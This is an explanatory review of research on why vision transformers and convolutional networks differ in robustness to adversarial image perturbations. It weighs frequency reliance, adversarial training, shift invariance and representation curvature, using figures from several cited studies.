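Kim, Kim and Lee also repeated their main comparison using only models trained on standard ImageNet and found similar trends, so a difference in training data is unlikely to have produced the contrast between pixel and phase attacks. However, they used existing checkpoints, so the test does not control for augmentation or optimiser.

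### How adversarial training changes convolutional networks

Adversarial training can change the frequencies a convolutional network is sensitive to without changing its architecture. Krishnamachari and colleagues summarise earlier tests with Fourier patterns, in which ordinarily trained convolutional networks were sensitive to all but the low frequencies, whereas adversarially trained ones were sensitive to low-frequency noise. Huang and colleagues found a shift in the same direction, with lower-frequency perturbations for their adversarially trained ResNet-18s.

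*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reports that, for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet, the accuracy curves for filtered clean and filtered adversarial images separated at low and middle frequencies, as they did for the paper's ordinarily trained transformers. Accuracy on the adversarial images then levelled off at each network's robust accuracy instead of dropping sharply.

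A convolutional network can therefore produce the pattern that the paper presents as typical of transformers, so the pattern is not a reliable sign that a model uses attention. Part of the change may come from better accuracy on blurred images, which leaves more accuracy to lose.

The same paper reports that adversarial and clean images differ mainly at middle and high frequencies for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This appears to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding, but the paper plots the ratio of the adversarial image's amplitude to the clean image's, which exaggerates changes at frequencies where a photograph has little content.

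### Adversarially trained networks of both kinds

Liu and colleagues measured how much ordinarily and adversarially trained networks from both families rely on high frequencies. For each image that a network classified correctly, they found the narrowest low-pass filter that preserved the correct classification, then averaged the bandwidths of these filters. A lower average means that the network needs less fine detail. Averaging only over correctly classified images reduces the problem of comparing networks with different clean accuracy.

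The table shows eight of their networks. The last column gives the adversarially trained network's percentage accuracy on 1,000 images under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 4 grey levels.

| Network | Bandwidth needed, ordinary training | Bandwidth needed, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 30.0 | 24.9 | 42.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.1 | 22.5 | 56.8 |
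| ConvNeXt-L | 26.7 | 21.9 | 60.1 |
| ViT-S | 29.1 | 22.5 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 | 49.7 |
| Swin-S | 30.5 | 21.6 | 55.6 |
| Swin-B | 28.1 | 21.6 | 57.3 |

After ordinary training, ResNet-50 needed a wider filter than ViT-S, a network of similar size, as premise 1 predicts. But the difference was only 3.0, whereas adversarial training reduced the required width by 9.3 for ResNet-50 and by 4.8 to 8.9 for the other seven networks. The training method therefore affected reliance on high frequencies more than the choice between these two architectures did. The families also overlap. After ordinary training, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B needed equally wide filters, and ViT-B needed a slightly wider one.

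After adversarial training, ResNet-50 and ViT-S relied on fine detail almost equally, yet ViT-S was still 9.6 points more robust. Lower reliance on fine detail is therefore a poor explanation for the remaining gap. The activation function is a better candidate if Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 used the standard ReLU, since replacing ReLU with GELU raised robustness by 9.1 points in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

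ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, which are also similar in size, fit the frequency explanation even less well. After adversarial training, ConvNeXt-B needed the wider filter but was 7.1 points more robust. Across the eight networks, those that needed narrower filters tended to be more robust, but the rank correlation is only 0.57, which could easily arise by chance with so few networks. These figures measure reliance, so they don't show how sensitive each network was to an attack in a given band.

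Liu and colleagues used the same three-step PGD attack to generate the training images, but they based the basic transformer recipe on the one for Swin and considered some of the newer techniques unsuitable for older designs such as ResNets. They therefore did not establish that one recipe suits all these networks. Adding augmentation, softened labels and weight averaging raised Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6% robust accuracy, a much larger change than the half-point difference between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B.

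They attributed the robustness of the newer designs to patch-like input, larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers, not to self-attention. ConvNeXt's results make that plausible, because it nearly matches Swin without attention. However, ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet in all these respects, so comparing the two can't show which ones matter.

None of these studies trained both architectures adversarially with one recipe and then attacked each within the same low and high frequency bands under the same L2 limit, which is the obvious next experiment. Nor did any make Fourier heat maps for such a pair. Bai and colleagues' GELU ResNet-50 and DeiT-S would be good candidates even though their recipes are not fully shared, because their clean and robust accuracies are almost equal. If the ResNet were still much more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and DeiT-S to low-frequency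 ones, their similar robustness would show that this difference in frequency sensitivity gives neither architecture an overall advantage.

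## Whether changing frequency reliance changes robustness

In the 2021 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, the networks most sensitive to high-frequency perturbations were also the easiest to fool. Their reliance on high frequencies might have made them easier to fool, or some other property might have caused both. To find out, researchers have to change a network's frequency reliance and see whether its robustness changes too. Most experiments of this kind use convolutional networks.

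### A near-perfect correlation

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found a similar correlation and then tested whether it was causal. (The first author is Zhenan Shao, not Rulin Shao.)

The experiments started with ResNet-18s that had received "neural guidance". As these networks learned to classify photographs, a second training goal pushed the output of their second-to-last layer to resemble human brain activity recorded in a scanner. The recordings came from seven regions along the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas people use to recognise objects. Networks guided by later regions were more robust. Guidance by random signals, or by brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not have this benefit.

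Zhenan Shao and colleagues attacked each network with PGD at a limit of 4 grey levels and measured how the perturbation's energy was spread over frequencies. They call this a reliance profile, but in the terms used here it is a perturbation spectrum. Their robustness score was the area under the curve of accuracy at limits from 1 to 7 grey levels. The table gives the rank correlation between the change in each band's share of the energy and the change in robustness for seven guided networks and three controls. Both changes are relative to an unguided network.

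| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Zhenan Shao and colleagues call the band from 28 to 56 cycles the "human channel" and credit its discovery to Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. By their account, noise in this band badly impaired people's ability to recognize objects, while noise outside it had little effect. Convolutional networks used a wider and more variable range of frequencies, and those that concentrated more on the human channel tended to be more robust.

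The correlations don't fit a simple contrast between low and high frequencies. Rulin Shao and colleagues' "high-frequency" block starts at 16 cycles in each direction, so it overlaps both the band with the strongest positive correlation and the band with the strongest negative one. The correlations also aren't independent, because the shares must add up to 100%, so a rise in one band forces a fall elsewhere.

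### Steering networks towards a band

To test for a causal effect, Zhenan Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet classes and replaced some of the training images with phase-scrambled copies. For a wave with phase $\phi$, they drew a random phase $\phi_r$ and computed a new one:

$$\phi'=\angle\left(Me^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\right).$$

Here $\angle$ gives the angle of a complex number, and the mask $M$ depends on frequency. Each wave keeps its position where $M=1$ and gets a random one where $M=0$, but its amplitude doesn't change. A scrambled copy therefore has recognisable structure only in the chosen band, and the other bands contain a realistic amount of meaningless detail. Networks that depend on the other bands will misclassify such images, so training should make them rely more on the chosen band. The test images were ordinary photographs.

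One mask preserved the human channel and another preserved only frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Two more copied the frequency response of Gaussian blurs from earlier studies that had made networks more robust by training them on blurred images. A blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels gives a weight of about 0.5 at 28 cycles and 0.06 at 56, so it also preserves part of the human channel. The earlier benefit could therefore have come from the human channel rather than the low frequencies.

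The published parameters centre the human-channel mask at $2^{4.5}\approx 22.6$ cycles, below the intended band. The intended centre is 1.75 times this value, which is also the ratio of a 224-pixel image to a 128-pixel one, so the discrepancy may come from a difference in units. The measured perturbation spectra did rise in the intended band.

Networks steered towards the human channel became markedly less robust than the baseline, and a stronger bias reduced their robustness further, even though this band had shown a correlation of 0.98. Steering towards low frequencies left robustness about the same or raised it slightly. Steering towards both bands gave spectra most like those of the guided networks, but these networks were also less robust than the baseline.

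Zhenan Shao and colleagues tested whether a network needs a particular frequency band by scrambling only that band during training. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more.

Because the guided networks had started from pre-trained weights, Zhenan Shao and colleagues also trained low-frequency networks with a closely matched recipe. The spectra of these networks shifted towards low frequencies about two to four times as far as those of the guided networks. Yet the network steered towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles was no more robust than any of the guided networks, and the one trained with a mixture of blur masks was only as robust as a guided network whose spectrum had barely shifted towards low frequencies. Shao and colleagues concluded that the guided networks' altered spectra were probably a by-product of more human-like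 representations and not the main cause of their robustness.

The spectrum can shift without a gain in robustness because it shows only each band's share of the perturbation's energy. For a linear classifier, the energy of the smallest successful perturbation in each band is proportional to that band's squared weight. Suppose the squared weights are 1 for the low band and 9 for the high band, so 10% of the energy is low-frequency. Either raising the low band's squared weight to 4 or cutting the high band's to 2.25 increases this share to 31%. But raising the low band's weight makes the classifier more sensitive overall, while cutting the high band's makes it less sensitive. Phase scrambling may raise the low band's weight too much. It also trains a network to ignore random content in a band, and tolerance of random changes is a poor predictor of how a network responds to an attack.

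The experiment shows that shifting the spectrum is not enough to make a ResNet-18 robust. It did not include a transformer, and its robustness tests used only PGD. It changed frequency dependence only through the training images, and Zhenan Shao and colleagues acknowledge that constraints built into the architecture might work differently.

### Building a low-frequency preference into the network

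Bu, Huang and Cui, in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023), built such a constraint into convolutional networks, partly inspired by findings that transformers smooth their feature maps. After each stage of the network, they added a module that splits the feature map $x$ into a low-frequency part $\hat{x}$ and a remainder, then recombines them as

$$\alpha\hat{x}+(1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x}).$$

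The network learns a value of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 for each channel. In the last stage of one network, $\alpha$ averaged 0.77, which gives high frequencies about 0.3 times the weight of low ones.

Bu and colleagues combined the module with several kinds of adversarial training. The table shows results for training on PGD examples. Each pair of figures gives percent accuracy without and then with the module. AutoAttack's perturbations were limited to 8 grey levels. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

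| Dataset and network | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.1 → 82.9 | 47.4 → 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 51.4 → 51.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.8 → 58.8 | 22.4 → 25.2 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 86.6 → 86.5 | 59.3 → 60.5 |

The gains are small but consistent. The module is unlikely to have produced them by hiding gradients from the attack, because its filter is linear and AutoAttack includes a method that doesn't use gradients.

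Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with frequency. If $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.5, the formula reduces to $x/2$, so the module halves the feature map without changing its mix of frequencies. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this version of the module scored 53.9% under 20-step PGD, compared with 54.2% when $\alpha$ was fixed at 0.9 and 54.8% when it was learned. The 54.8% matches Bu and colleagues' result for the module trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. Their TRADES network without the module scored 52.5%. If that is the right baseline, more than half of the improvement occurred without any filtering.

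The cut-off frequency had an effect of its own. When Bu and colleagues reduced it to a quarter of its initial value, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.1% to 50.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.3%. A stronger low-frequency preference therefore seems to make an adversarially trained convolutional network more robust, but only by about one percentage point. By comparison, replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by nine points in the ImageNet experiment by Bai, Mei and colleagues.

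### Teaching transformers to use fine detail

If ViTs are robust because they rely little on high frequencies, training them to use high frequencies more should make them less robust. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained ViTs this way in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, though their aim was higher accuracy on clean images.

The first comparison was between a ViT-B and two ResNets, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained with the same data augmentation. The ViT was the most accurate on unfiltered ImageNet images (82.0%, against 79.8% and 81.6%). It also did better than the ResNets on low-pass-filtered images but worse on high-pass-filtered ones. This pattern supports premise 1, and differences in augmentation can't explain it.

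Jiawang Bai and colleagues then trained the ViT on a mixture of clean images and adversarial ones made with three PGD steps and perturbations limited to 2 grey levels. In one version, the perturbations contained only frequencies above about 107 cycles per image in at least one direction, close to the maximum of 112. This improved the ViT's accuracy on high-pass images and raised its ordinary accuracy to 83.0%. Low-frequency perturbations left ordinary accuracy at 81.9%, and unrestricted ones raised it to 83.2%.

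This comparison measured accuracy on clean images, not robustness to attacks. Results from attacking these networks would also be hard to interpret, because adversarial training can increase robustness directly, regardless of how it affects a network's use of fine detail. The last third of the training used only ordinary images, which could have undone some of that effect.

Distillation is a better test, though an indirect one. Training ViT-B to imitate a convolutional network raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6%, and Jiawang Bai and colleagues attributed the gain mainly to better use of high frequencies. Rulin Shao and colleagues had found that a distilled DeiT-B/16 was about twice as robust as the undistilled version. If both effects occur in the same network, distillation makes a transformer both better at using high frequencies and more robust, which is the opposite of what the frequency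 explanation predicts. But the two results come from separate studies, and accuracy on high-pass images doesn't measure sensitivity to high-frequency attacks.

### Removing high frequencies from attacked images

A preprocessing defence alters an image before the network classifies it, to try to remove any perturbation. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) tested several such defences on 1,000 ImageNet images that every network had classified correctly. They attacked the images using PGD with a limit of 4 grey levels. The table shows the percentage misclassified after each defence.

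| Network | No defence | Median filter | JPEG | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 90.2 | 35.9 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 99.9 | 58.1 | 25.0 | 22.8 |
| ResNet50 | 98.7 | 61.4 | 27.9 | 26.9 |
| VGG16 | 99.6 | 94.1 | 73.8 | 55.0 |

The median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Like JPEG compression, it removes mainly fine detail. Both defences helped ResNet50 much more than ViT-B/16, as one would expect if the perturbations harmed the ViT through lower frequencies. T2T-ViT-14 behaved like the ResNet, as it did in Rulin Shao and colleagues' test with high-frequency perturbations. VGG16, an older convolutional network, also benefited much less than ResNet50, so the contrast isn't simply between transformers and convolutional networks.

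Plain ViTs did benefit from other kinds of preprocessing. Non-local means averages each patch with similar patches nearby, which can remove coarser disturbances as well as fine noise. It reduced ViT-B/16's error rate to 35.9%, not far above the ResNet's 26.9%.

None of these defences worked well against an attacker who took them into account. When Aldahdooh and colleagues optimised the perturbations to survive preprocessing, the error rate after JPEG compression rose to 85.4% for ResNet50 and 94.8% for ViT-B/16. An attack on the ResNet can therefore succeed without the fine detail that the ordinary attack relied on. In the same study, ResNet50 was more robust than ViT-B/16 to PGD with a limit of one grey level, so this ViT had no advantage in that test for the preprocessing results to explain.

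Aldahdooh and colleagues also showed perturbation spectra for example images. The perturbations for ResNet50 were concentrated at low frequencies, while those for ViTs were spread across the spectrum. Yet removing fine detail undid much of the attack on ResNet50, so the perturbation may have had most of its energy at low frequencies but done most of its damage at high ones.

### Shift-invariance

 

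*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) links lower robustness to shift invariance, a convolutional network's tendency to respond to a pattern wherever it lies. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network adds up one stripe detector's responses at $k$ separate positions, and the image has a stripe of strength $a$ at one of them. An attacker can cancel the total by adding an opposing stripe of strength $a/k$ at every position. This change has an L2 size of $a/\sqrt{k}$, whereas the attacker would need a change of size $a$ if the detector looked at only one position.

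In Benz and colleagues' striped-image test, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a perturbation about 2.2 times as large for the ViT as for the convolutional network. The simple detector would give about the same ratio with five positions. The fully connected network was almost as hard to fool as the ViT, although it has neither patches nor attention, so the result suggests a weakness of convolution more than a strength of transformers. Another attack, DDN, needed a perturbation of 59.99 to fool the ViT, but this was not the smallest that would work, since Carlini–Wagner succeeded with 27.82.

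Unlike the frequency explanation, the shift-invariance explanation predicts that two networks with the same frequency dependence can differ in robustness if one is more shift-invariant. It also predicts that convolutional networks are vulnerable to coarse patterns as well as fine ones.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* reports that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, is much less shift-invariant and much more robust than VGG networks. ViTs are likewise less shift-invariant and more robust than BiT ResNets. The paper acknowledges having no firm theoretical basis for comparing shift invariance across these networks. MLP-Mixer also fits this pattern, because it depends on fine detail but doesn't slide its filters over the image.

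Two other results fit the shift-invariance explanation less well. In Rulin Shao and colleagues' tests, the low-frequency part of the perturbation harmed ViT-B/16 and a ResNet about equally, but the explanation predicts more harm to the ResNet. Bai, Mei and colleagues also closed the robustness gap between adversarially trained networks by changing the ResNet's activation function, even though the ResNet kept the sliding filters that are supposed to make it shift-invariant.

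Shift-invariance and frequency dependence are hard to separate completely as explanations. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that reusing small filters at every position encourages a network to use high frequencies, so removing that reuse would change both.

### Curvature of the representation

In *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, Kim and colleagues found that the transformers they tested were harder to fool than the convolutional networks, even though the transformers were underconfident and the convolutional networks were overconfident. An underconfident model is right more often than its stated probabilities imply. Low confidence usually suggests that an image lies near a decision boundary and should be easy to push across it. Kim and colleagues argued that the curvature of the transformers' representation space makes a nearby boundary hard for gradient attacks to find.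 The frequency explanation doesn't cover confidence.

Curvature also predicts differences between images within one network. In ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, images fell into two groups. Their features travelled a short distance before the label changed if the path was nearly straight, and a long distance if it curved sharply. Images with sharply curved paths resisted the ten-step attack at limits of 0.001 and 0.002, about the size at which ViTs had their advantage in the founding studies. A network's average frequency profile gives no reason to expect this split.

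If curvature protects a network only by making gradients misleading, its advantage should disappear under attacks that don't use gradients. But in Benz and colleagues' tests, the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, needed a perturbation more than twice as large for ViT-B/16 as for ResNet-50. This kind of curvature therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Curvature might help to explain the effect of the activation function, which the frequency explanation does not obviously account for. GELU contributed to curvature in Kim and colleagues' tests, and it also made Bai, Mei and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet as robust as DeiT-S. Testing this link would require measuring curvature in ResNets that differ only in their activation function.

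Curvature depends on training as well as architecture. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington et al., 2023) used a different measure of curvature and found that a standard ViT-B/16 produces a representation more curved than its input pixels. The same architecture trained without labels, with DINO, produces a representation that is less curved than the standard ViT's but still more curved than the input.
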